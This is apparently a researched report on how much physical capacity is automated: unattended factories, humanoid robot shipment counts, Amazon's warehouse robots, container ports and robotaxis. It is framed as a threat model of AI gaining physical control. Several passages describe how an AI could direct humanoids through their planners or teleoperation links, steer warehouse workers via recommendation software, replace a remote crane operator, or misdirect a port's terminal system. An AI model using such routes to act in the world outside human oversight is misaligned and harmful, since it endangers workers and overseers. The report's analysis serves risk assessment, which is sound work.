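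Phones and robot cabinets also suit this kind of production because each line repeats the same work many times. Siemens, which sells factory software, acknowledges that running without staff is easy for a standard product on a fixed schedule and harder for complex products with many versions. AMT advises most manufacturers to think about unattended processes rather than whole unattended factories. FANUC and Xiaomi both fit this description, since many of their machines work with nobody beside them, but people still bring material, deal with faults and maintain the equipment. Without those people, production would stop as soon as a component reel ran out or a jam occurred that the robots could not clear.

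No count of unattended factories seems to exist, and any count would depend heavily on the definition. China grades its "smart factories" in four tiers, but the official criteria, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (2025), do not measure whether a factory runs unattended. For the basic tier, a factory must connect its key equipment to a network, monitor it in real time and automate its key production steps, all of which it can do with a full shift of workers on the floor.

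## Humanoid and other general-purpose robots

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and either two legs or a wheeled base. Makers promote it as a general-purpose machine for places built for people. In principle it could load a machine tool, clear a jam and carry the finished part away, the jobs for which automated factories still need people. An AI that could direct enough capable humanoids would need far less human help. But makers shipped only about 32,000 to 60,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, around 1% of the number of industrial robots in use. Most went to laboratories, classrooms and stages.

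### Why the counts disagree

The lowest estimate of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 is 19,100, from the market research firm Smart Analytics Global, as reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the number above 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

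Two Chinese industry bodies give much higher totals. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted over 30,000 robots from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted over 40,000, or 97% of the world total, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

The three research firms also published figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figure for all other makers.

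| First half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |

IDC credits both leading makers with fewer robots than Counterpoint does, but its total is the highest of the three because it counts more robots from smaller companies. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so a research firm that tracks only the larger ones will miss many robots. Estimates for 2025 differ in the same way. Omdia, a British consultancy, gave Leju Robotics 4% of a world total of about 13,000, or roughly 500 robots, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). The Scene Application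 Alliance put Leju above 2,000 that year, and Chinese makers together at about 20,000, according to the website CNMRA.

Counts of humanoids also depend on which robots qualify. Smart Analytics Global's total for AgiBot includes compact and wheeled models as well as full-size ones, according to Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* (2026). Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). Definitions of "full-size" also differ. IDC sets the minimum height at 1.5 metres, as Zhang noted in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景* (2026). UBTech, another Chinese maker, sets it at 1.6 metres and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

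UBTech sold 1,079 robots in 2025 that met its own definition. It also sold 12,759 "non-embodied" humanoids for 48 million yuan, according to Humanoid.guide's *UBTECH Humanoid Revenue Surges in 2025 Results*. That is about 3,800 yuan ($540) each, so they were probably toys or small classroom robots. Counting them would have nearly doubled Omdia's world total.

Counting orders as shipments could raise a total further. According to UBTECH (2026), UBTech had taken 13,361 orders for robots in its U1 series by the series' launch on June 30, 2026. The series includes a model with only half a torso. By Counterpoint's figures, UBTech delivered only about 970 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Adding the U1 orders would raise Counterpoint's world total by 60%.

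Either choice could explain the high Chinese totals, but neither Tao and Zhang nor ChinaTechNews describes how the two bodies counted. Leaving out foreign makers does not explain the high totals, because it should make them smaller.

Counterpoint's figures are the most convenient for estimating how many humanoids exist. It counted 16,000 installations in 2025, and a spokesman told Daily Maverick that 2024 was a year of mostly prototypes. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. These add up to about 54,000 by the end of September.

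By its own count, AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times. The analysts' estimates for the company since the start of 2025 add up to about 19,500. The close match only weakly confirms the estimates, because analysts partly rely on what the companies tell them. No one seems to have counted the humanoids that have broken down or gone into storage, so the number in working order is probably below 54,000.

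### The makers

In the table below, the figures for the third quarter of 2026 are Counterpoint's total of 16,000 multiplied by the market shares in Prime's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Omdia's 2025 estimates for individual makers come from Robotics & Automation News and Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

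| | 2025 (Omdia) | 2025 (Chinese alliance) | First half of 2026 (Counterpoint) | Third quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | over 5,100 | over 5,000 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 5,000 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | over 1,000 | about 970 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | not listed | over 1,000 | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Leju | about 500 | over 2,000 | 650 | not in top five |
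| Figure (US) | 200–300 | – | – | not in top five |
| Agility (US) | about 150 | – | – | not in top five |
| Tesla (US) | about 150 | – | – | not in top five |

A maker's shipment and sales figures can also differ. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that Unitree's prospectus gives 5,215 sold. Some robots may have left the factory before Unitree recorded the sale.

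Chinese makers shipped 95% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026 according to IDC, and 97% according to Smart Analytics Global. Chinese customers bought 78% or 85%, depending on the count. Figure, Agility and Tesla together shipped only about 500 robots in 2025. Omdia's list does not name 1X, which makes a home humanoid, so 1X is among the "others" that shared 10% of the market. The Scene Application Alliance estimates that 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025 and that 30% of those went to North America. North America would therefore have received about 1,800 Chinese robots, several times what the three American companies shipped. New US rules generally keep out new foreign models, but models that already have authorization remain on sale.

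There seems to be no equally good count of four-legged robots. Humanoids brought in over 51% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, overtaking its four-legged robots for the first time, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. The four-legged robots are much cheaper, so Unitree probably still sold more of them.

Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. At that rate, annual shipments would double in a little over seven months. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted shipments of 510,000 in 2030, and by the end of September IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but if Counterpoint's figures are right, Chinese makers had already passed that number by September.

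### Where the robots go

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data, according to Counterpoint. Reception, guiding and other services took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. IDC similarly puts the share going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres at 69%, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

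Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, attributes more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial" uses. The word "commercial" may explain much of the difference. For example, AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows, a use that one firm could classify as entertainment and another as commercial.

Service work grew quickly in the third quarter. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and Galbot's robots now work routinely in pharmacies through a project with the delivery company Meituan. Industrial and warehouse projects are still mostly experimental, according to a Counterpoint analyst cited by Infox.ru.

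Based on Counterpoint's percentages, factories took about 2,900 humanoids in six months and warehouses about 1,100, while factories install about 300,000 industrial robots in the same time. Conventional industrial robots also do most of the factory work that uses newer AI. IDC (2026) valued China's market for factory robots that perceive and adapt to their surroundings at 5.74 billion yuan in 2025. Systems built on conventional industrial robots made up 3.62 billion yuan, or 63%.

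### What humanoids do in factories

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of a factory trial. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional arms welded them. Figure reports that its robots ran for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Its targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and correct placement of more than 99% of parts in each shift.

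The trial shows that a humanoid can keep doing repetitive factory work, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, about half a working year for one machine. Industrial arms have also done this task for decades, so the trial is weak evidence that humanoids can do jobs that arms cannot.

UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for 16 hours a day would still do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

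Agility's robot, Digit, has worked since 2024 in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where it moves plastic boxes called totes onto a conveyor. By November 2025, after about 17 months, the Digits there had moved 100,000 totes, or roughly 200 a day. A person moving one tote a minute would move 200 in under three and a half hours.

AgiBot has more than 1,000 robots working in Chinese factories, according to a company executive cited by Modern Robotics & A.I. Counterpoint reports that the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson use groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on their production lines. The number of robots at work is a poor measure of their usefulness without data on their speed and how often people have to step in.

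Battery life and strength also limit the work these robots can do. According to the makers' specifications, Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours and can hold about 2 kilograms in each arm. The Figure 02 used at BMW runs for about five hours and carries 20 kilograms. The Walker S2 carries 15 kilograms and can change its own battery in about three minutes, so it can work through a shift if charged batteries are available. An industrial arm draws power from the building and may lift hundreds of kilograms.

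Hands are harder to improve than batteries. A humanoid hand needs many small motors, sensors and cables in a tight space, and these parts bend or heat up with every grasp. In Figure's trial, the forearm failed most often, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics and wiring for its next model. Until hands last much longer, a large humanoid workforce would need a steady supply of spare parts and people or other robots to fit them.

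### From an instruction to a movement

When someone tells a humanoid to put a box on a shelf, several programs running at very different speeds turn the instruction into movement.

The slowest layer of control is a planner, usually a large model trained on text and images. It identifies the box and the shelf and divides the job into steps such as "walk to the table" and "pick up the box". A learned policy, the kind of neural network that already guides some factory arms, then turns camera images and the current step into movements of the arms, hands and body. A vision-language-action model combines vision, language and movement in this way. Beneath it, a balance controller places the feet and shifts the robot's weight. Joint controllers calculate how hard each motor should push, often about a thousand times a second, and the motors' own electronics adjust the current even faster.

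Helix, which Figure introduced in February 2025, runs two models on the robot at different speeds. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and the smaller one, with 80 million, adjusts the upper body 200 times a second.

Engineers train robots to balance mainly by trial and error in simulation, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. They rely more on human demonstrations to teach robots to work with their hands. Some developers now add a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after each movement. Counterpoint expects world models to help robots with long tasks and unfamiliar situations.

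An outside AI could direct a robot without replacing all these programs. If the robot's planner accepts instructions over a network, the AI could send "put the box on the shelf" and leave the movements to the robot's own policy. The AI could then be slow, run in a distant data centre and lack any ability to control motors, but it could request only actions that the policy had learned. Developers already connect outside language models to humanoids in this way. Tao and Zhang describe robots that inspect electrical cabinets for China's State Grid. The robots use State Grid's own language model together with the robot maker's software to read work orders, find the cabinets and inspect them.

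Balance and joint control have to run on the robot itself, because even a short network delay could make it fall. A humanoid that lost its connection might therefore stay upright but receive no new work. Makers may also keep their own connection to the robots, as they do with some factory arms. Zhang reports that AgiBot leases out robots and maintains them remotely.

### People at the controls

Teleoperation makes it hard to judge a humanoid from a video, because a robot under human control can look just like one acting by itself. At a Tesla event in October 2024, remote operators helped the company's Optimus robots talk and serve drinks. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it planned for remote staff to guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

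Some contests now reward autonomy. IDC reports that 38% of the teams in Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, including the winner, used fully autonomous navigation. The rest relied on people to some extent. Running a marked course is much easier to automate than housework, because the robot does not have to handle objects.

Teleoperation also produces training data. An operator wearing a headset or motion-tracking gloves makes a robot fold a shirt or sort parts while a computer records the camera images and the movements. After many repetitions, engineers train a policy to produce similar movements from the images alone. Several centres in China use Leju's robots to collect this data, so some of the humanoids counted in the shipment figures routinely operate under human control.

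An AI with access to a teleoperation link could control the robot's hands directly, if it could interpret the video and respond quickly enough. A service like 1X's would also let it direct human operators, who might not know whether a request came from a person or a program.

### Tests of AI models with robots

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical settings, studied planning in *Butter-Bench* (2025). It connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser sensor. The robot had no arms, so the test left out grasping. Ordinary software handled the low-level driving, while each model chose where to go, took pictures and exchanged messages with people in an office. The tasks included finding a package, working out which bag probably held butter and waiting until someone collected the delivery.

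The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people using the same controls completed 95%. Models had particular trouble planning routes in several stages and noticing what people were doing. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robotics did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robot did the driving itself, so these failures came mainly from the models' poor understanding of the space and the people in it.

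*Project Fetch* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether an AI helps people program an unfamiliar robot. Two teams of four Anthropic employees with little robotics experience each received a four-legged robot, but only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. The teams first steered the robots with the maker's controller, then connected their own computers and sensors, and then tried to make the robots find and fetch a beach ball by themselves.

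The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team lost hours to conflicting instructions online. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball fully autonomously, although the Claude team came close. Because there were only two teams, differences in skill could account for part of the result.

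A third test, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, was a competition for learned policies led by Stanford researchers. It set 50 household jobs for a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. Many of the jobs take several minutes, so one dropped object or missed grasp can make later steps fail.

These tests all used models from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. The results suggest which abilities may improve first. Connecting to a robot and writing code for it is mostly software work, and the Claude team was already much faster at it. Better language models could also raise the Butter-Bench scores without any change to the robot. Dexterity depends more on robot training data and on hands durable enough for repeated practice.

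## Robots in warehouses, parcel centres and container ports

Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 (47%) of the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, according to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). About 81,800 of the 102,900 logistics robots sold in 2024 were mobile robots for moving goods within a site, according to *Sales of mobile robots in intralogistics are increasing worldwide* (2025).

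Sales of logistics robots rose from 102,900 in 2024 to 117,500 in 2025, an increase of 14%, but the IFR reports growth of 21%. The figures differ because the IFR publishes what a sample of suppliers reports, without scaling it up to the whole industry. The sample had 294 suppliers for 2024 and 238 for 2025, according to the IFR, while *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) counts 944 producers worldwide. A similar mismatch appeared a year earlier, when the IFR first put 2023 sales at nearly 113,000, then described the 102,900 sold in 2024 as a rise of 14%. The growth rates are probably a better guide than the totals, if they compare the same suppliers in both years. At 21% a year, sales would double in a little over three and a half years.

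The changing sample is also one reason service robots have no stock figure like the one for industrial robots. To produce one, the IFR would have to assume how long each kind of machine lasts and add up incomplete returns from different groups of companies. It strongly discourages combining its yearly reports. The only service-robot fleet it counts is the robots that suppliers rent out, which numbered just over 24,500 in 2024 across all professional uses.

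Reported sales from 2023 to 2025 add up to about 333,000 logistics robots. This is a rough minimum because the figures leave out many suppliers. Most of these robots are probably still in use.

The IFR's count also seems to leave out the largest fleet, Amazon's. Amazon builds robots for its own warehouses and had deployed more than 750,000 by late 2024, an average of over 60,000 a year since it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. Yet the IFR counted only 8,927 professional service robots sold by all suppliers in the Americas in 2023. Robots that Amazon makes for itself are never sold, so they would not appear in sales figures. Amazon's fleet and three years of other companies' sales add up to at least 1.3 million machines.

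### Amazon's million robots

Amazon delivered its millionth robot to a warehouse in Japan in mid-2025, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers*. Its robots were spread over more than 300 sites, an average of roughly 3,300 each. In October 2026 the company still gave its total only as "over a million". Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses that the total may be as high as 1.5 million. If Amazon went from 750,000 to a million in about nine months before mid-2025 and kept up that pace, it would have almost 1.5 million by now. But the 750,000 figure may have been out of date when Amazon published it, in which case growth has been slower.

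Nearly all of these machines carry things but can't grasp them. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that the company had only several thousand arms able to handle goods or parcels (Zhong, 2026, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, on the Chinese site Huxiu). That is less than 1% of the fleet.

The table draws mainly on Amazon's own descriptions. The weight limits for Cardinal and Sparrow come from CFi.CN's *亚马逊Q2加速配送部署百万机器人 股价涨15%* (2026), and the description of Pegasus comes from GeekWire.

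| Robot | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hercules | Slides under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker | Lifts about 567 kg; stays on a floor with coded markers |
| Titan | Does the same with bulky goods and pallets | Lifts twice as much; also stays on a closed floor |
| Pegasus | Carries single parcels on a small conveyor belt | Needs something else to load it |
| Proteus | Moves carts of parcels to the loading dock | Moves freely among people, but only with carts |
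| Robin | Lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups and puts them on mobile robots | Handles packed parcels only |
| Cardinal | Reads a parcel's label and places it in the right cart | Up to 23 kg |
| Sparrow | Moves single products between containers | Up to 5.4 kg |
| Vulcan | Puts products into crowded shelves and takes them out | In use at a few sites |

In a warehouse without mobile robots, workers who collect orders spend about 70% of their time searching and travelling, according to *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019). A mobile robot that brings shelves to the worker removes most of that work without having to recognise or grasp products. This is probably why Amazon could deploy hundreds of thousands of these robots before it had a reliable robotic arm.

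The fleet is also less versatile than its size suggests. A Hercules can lift more than half a tonne, but only if the load stands on legs of the right height. Hercules and Titan work on closed floors that only authorised specialists may enter, and they navigate by reading markers on the ground. In a car park, a Hercules would have no markers to follow and probably no load it could lift.

Within the warehouse, software already directs these robots. Each Hercules robot works out the details of its own movements, but a central planning program sets its overall direction. DeepFleet, a newer AI model, is meant to help the planner shorten journeys. An AI with access to the planner could send any shelf to any station, even if it couldn't steer a robot itself. In June 2026 Amazon also presented an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils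 new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

### From the arriving truck to the departing parcel

The table shows how a well-equipped Amazon warehouse handles a newly arrived paperback that a customer has ordered. Few sites have every machine listed, and people do more of the steps at older ones.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading | Workers take boxes and pallets off the truck, with forklifts and conveyors | People |
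| Checking in | A worker opens the box, looks for damage and puts the book in a tote | People |
| Stowing | Someone pushes the book into a free space on a fabric shelving unit, called a pod | Mostly people; Vulcan at a few sites |
| Storage | A Hercules carries the pod away and later brings it to a picking station | Machine |
| Picking | Someone finds the book among the other products in its compartment and takes it out | Mostly people; Vulcan at a few sites |
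| Packing | A machine measures the order and makes a paper bag to fit; workers pack many other orders in boxes | Shared |
| Sorting | Robin puts the parcel on a mobile robot, or Cardinal puts it in a cart | Machine, with people for damaged parcels and jams |
| To the dock | Pegasus carries the parcel, or Proteus moves the cart | Machine |
| Loading | Workers move the parcels onto the truck | People |

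Fortune (2024) reported from a warehouse in Tennessee where robots brought parcels to the exit docks and people loaded them onto trucks. People still do most of the handling before and after the machines carry goods the long distances inside the building.

Amazon says robots now help in some way with 75% of its deliveries, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon will soon deploy more bots than it employs people*. By that measure, a paperback counts as robot-assisted if a Hercules robot carried its shelf, even if people did everything else.

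Another widely quoted figure overstates the effect of the robots. GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the number of packages Amazon ships per employee rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 a year over a decade, and attributes the gain to automation. For the company's 1.56 million employees, 3,870 packages each comes to about 6 billion, close to the 5.9 billion orders that Amazon's own delivery network handled in 2023, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. The statistic therefore seems to cover only parcels that Amazon delivers itself. Ten years ago Amazon left most deliveries to other carriers, so much of the rise would have happened without any robots.

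Amazon's average number of employees per facility fell to about 670 in 2024, the lowest in at least 16 years. The company still had more than 1.5 million employees in October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

### Arms that stow and pick

Packed parcels are the easiest things for a robot arm to handle, because they are closed, mostly flat-sided and labelled. Amazon's Robin arm has moved more than 2 billion of them. Engineers first gave it simple rules, such as taking the largest parcel first, and later a model that learned from past attempts which grip was most likely to work. Zhong reports that, in tests of about 1.16 million attempts each, the learned method succeeded 93.73% of the time and the best set of rules 92.28%, a difference of roughly 16,500 failures.

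Loose products are harder for robots to handle. A single warehouse may hold more than a million different items, and workers store them mixed together in compartments with elastic bands across the front. Amazon's workers put items into these compartments more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of Vulcan that does this job.

A worker first rejects any items that are damaged or unsuitable, such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. The robot cell keeps up to 32 items in a rack. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it through the bands, and software estimates how much room each compartment would have if the contents were moved over. It then selects the item and compartment most likely to give a quick, successful stow. One device pulls the bands aside while the arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the compartment and pushes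 the contents to one side. Small conveyor belts inside the gripper feed the new item into the gap. The arm measures force to detect when the contents will not move further.

Amazon designed this machine to handle 80% of items. Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
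| Item did not fit and stayed in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot tries again later |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% | A person has to deal with it |
| An item was damaged | 0.2% | A person has to deal with it |
| Other faults, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | May cause trouble later |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed, the error rates imply that each cell drops or damages an item about every six minutes. One person can feed three cells, so the job still needs people, but fewer of them.

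A cell that ran 20 hours a day at 224 items an hour would stow about 1.6 million items a year. At that rate, roughly 7,000 cells could handle 80% of Amazon's 14 billion annual stows, with about 2,300 people feeding them at any one time. Reliability is a bigger obstacle than the number of machines, since Amazon has already built far more than 7,000 of its mobile robots. A drop every six minutes is tolerable in one cell with an attendant nearby, but 7,000 cells would drop about 70,000 items an hour.

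Taking out a particular item is harder still, because the robot can't choose an easier one. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the picking version of Vulcan, which uses a camera and a suction cup. Zhong reports that in the first three months of 2025 the robot received 6,561 requests that software had already screened. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of the attempts but only 71% of the requests it received. In about 19% of cases the robot could not get past the bands or find a safe way to grip the item, so the system sent the pod to a human station. Each of those failures adds a trip for a mobile robot and more traffic on the floor.

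Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the items in its warehouses, according to The Robot Report. That is the share of items the robot is able to handle, not the share it handles now. If the screening let through that 75% and the robot completed 71% of those, it would pick a little over half of all items without a person. All these results are from early 2025, and Amazon has had more than a year and a half to improve both versions since then.

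Sparrow moves single products between open containers, where no bands or shelf walls get in the way. Amazon says it can handle over 200 million different products, and it now uses foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, so that engineers don't have to write rules for each new kind of item. Suction arms like this still sometimes need human help. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) notes that an item left in its container only requires another attempt, while one dropped on the floor may require a person to step in or may obstruct other robots.

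Amazon expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to expand Vulcan in 2027. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a system of several arms that could already pick, stow and sort about 75% of item types at a test site. However, Amazon had stopped using the system by February 2026, although it kept the underlying technology.

The same announcement introduced Project Eluna, an AI system that monitors a building's data and recommends where managers should move workers to avoid a bottleneck. Such a system may be as useful as a robot arm to an AI directing work in a warehouse, because staff already follow instructions from software all day and a recommendation to move ten people to another station would not look unusual.

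### Storage grids and parcel centres

Some warehouses use systems from the Norwegian company AutoStore or the British company Ocado, which store products in identical bins. The bins stand in tall stacks, packed side by side in a frame with no aisles, and robots run on rails across the top. To fetch a bin, a robot stops above its stack, lowers a gripper on cables and lifts the bin out. If other bins are on top, robots move those first, which engineers call digging. The robot then takes the bin to a workstation, where a person or a robotic arm removes the product.

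Returned bins go back on top of the grid, so popular products stay near the surface and slow sellers sink, as *Minimizing Robot Digging Times to Retrieve Bins* (2023) explains. This keeps digging to a minimum until demand changes suddenly. AutoStore's customers include Puma, Best Buy and Siemens.

A grid automates storage almost completely, but its robots are even more specialised than Amazon's. They can lift only one type of bin and can't leave the rails. A stalled robot may also block the others from reaching the stacks beneath it, and a person may have to go onto the grid to remove it.

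Sorting in parcel centres is easier than the work in either kind of warehouse, because it doesn't require knowing what is inside the box. A camera reads the label, and a conveyor or small wheeled robot takes the parcel to the chute for its destination. People typically unload the trucks, turn parcels so that the label shows, and take away full bags.

The Chinese retailer JD.com became famous in 2018 for a Shanghai warehouse that both packed and sorted orders. Press reports said it handled about 200,000 orders a day with only four employees, all of whom looked after the robots. That figure is hard to compare with Amazon's 670 employees per facility, because a site can choose products that suit its machines, and a count of employees may leave out drivers and outside contractors. Like Xiaomi's phone factory, the warehouse is better evidence that machines can do nearly all of a well-chosen job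 than that a typical site could run with four people.

### How many warehouses have any automation

In 2016 the logistics company DHL estimated that 80% of warehouses were run by hand with no supporting automation. Another 15% were mechanised with equipment such as conveyors and sorters, and 5% were automated. Even the automated warehouses employed people.

Those shares date from 2016, and the sales figures indicate that automation has almost certainly spread since. But the share of warehouses with any automation was only 20% then, and it would have had to grow two and a half times to reach half. A fair guess is that between a quarter and a half of warehouses now have at least conveyors or sorters, and that far fewer have mobile robots. The share of goods that pass through automated warehouses must be higher than the share of warehouses that are automated, because companies automate their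 largest sites first.

### Container ports

Container terminals use much larger machines, and some of these machines have run without drivers since the 1990s. A standard container is a steel box about 6 or 12 metres long, with the same corner fittings worldwide. A machine that can lift one can lift nearly all of them, so ports avoid the variety of objects that makes Vulcan's work so difficult.

An automated terminal has up to three kinds of machine.

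- **Quay cranes** lift containers between the ship and the shore. In a remotely operated crane, the operator sits in a control room and watches camera images instead of riding in a cabin above the dock. Software often handles the middle of each trip. The operator takes over above the ship, which moves with the water and may not sit exactly where the plan has it.
- **Driverless carriers** take containers between the quay and the storage yard. Many are flat vehicles that follow markers buried in the ground. Others straddle a container and lift it themselves, so they don't have to wait for a crane.
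- **Automated stacking cranes** run on rails over long blocks of containers. They store each box, fetch it again and rearrange the stacks in quiet hours so that the next ones to leave are on top. A remote operator may still guide the last few metres when a crane lowers a box onto a truck, because the driver is close by.

A program called the terminal operating system sets where each container goes and assigns jobs to the machines. A semi-automated terminal usually has automated stacking cranes, but people drive the vehicles that carry containers between the yard and the quay. A fully automated terminal also has driverless carriers, though people may still operate its quay cranes remotely.

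Few container terminals are fully or partly automated. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, counted just over 50 in 2021, which had about 4% of the world's container terminal capacity. China has opened several more since.

Port automation has mostly saved labour rather than time. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, automated ports reported that their operating costs had fallen by 15% to 35%, but that their productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%. The International Transport Forum likewise concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. One likely reason is that human drivers improvise when a box is in the wrong place or a truck arrives late, while an automated system may stop until someone fixes the problem. Both studies are several years old, and better planning software may have narrowed the gap since.

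The remote quay crane is the most open of these machines to an AI seeking physical control. It can lift 40 tonnes or more, and its operator already works through cameras and a network link. As with other teleoperated machines, a program could replace the operator unless the crane's safety systems intervened. An AI could also do a lot of damage just by misdirecting the terminal operating system, because a yard with tens of thousands of nearly identical containers is useless if nobody knows which is which.

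People still do much of the work around the ship. Dockworkers called lashers secure containers on deck with long steel rods, which they tighten by hand, and workers at the next port release them. Others fit and remove twist-locks, the metal connectors that join stacked containers at the corners. Workers also tie up the ship, plug in refrigerated containers, inspect damaged boxes and repair the cranes. Some ports have machines that remove twist-locks on the quay, but lashers work in narrow gaps between stacks on a moving ship, with heavy rods and rusty fittings. Without them, an automated terminal could still move containers around its yard, but most container ships could not safely sail with a full deck.

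## Robotaxis and driverless trucks

In late 2026, probably about 10,000 robotaxis worldwide carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. That figure excludes test cars and cars with a safety driver (an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over), which company fleet totals often include. Probably no more than a few hundred heavy trucks carry freight on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Small, slow driverless delivery vans in China probably outnumber the robotaxis.

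### How many robotaxis there are

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the largest well-documented fleet. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company has to tell the regulator how many vehicles it affects, so recalls give a more exact count than Waymo's rounded announcements. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown by city from September, with more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The minimums for all the listed cities add up to a little over 3,600, which is fewer than the 4,488 recalled, but some of those may be on test or waiting to enter service.

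The next two fleets are Chinese. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had over 2,300 on October 31, including about 600 in the Middle East, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Neither total separates cars with an attendant from cars without one. Pony AI runs all three of its newest models without attendants, but it was still testing in Manchester and only starting to deploy in Hangzhou and Chongqing.

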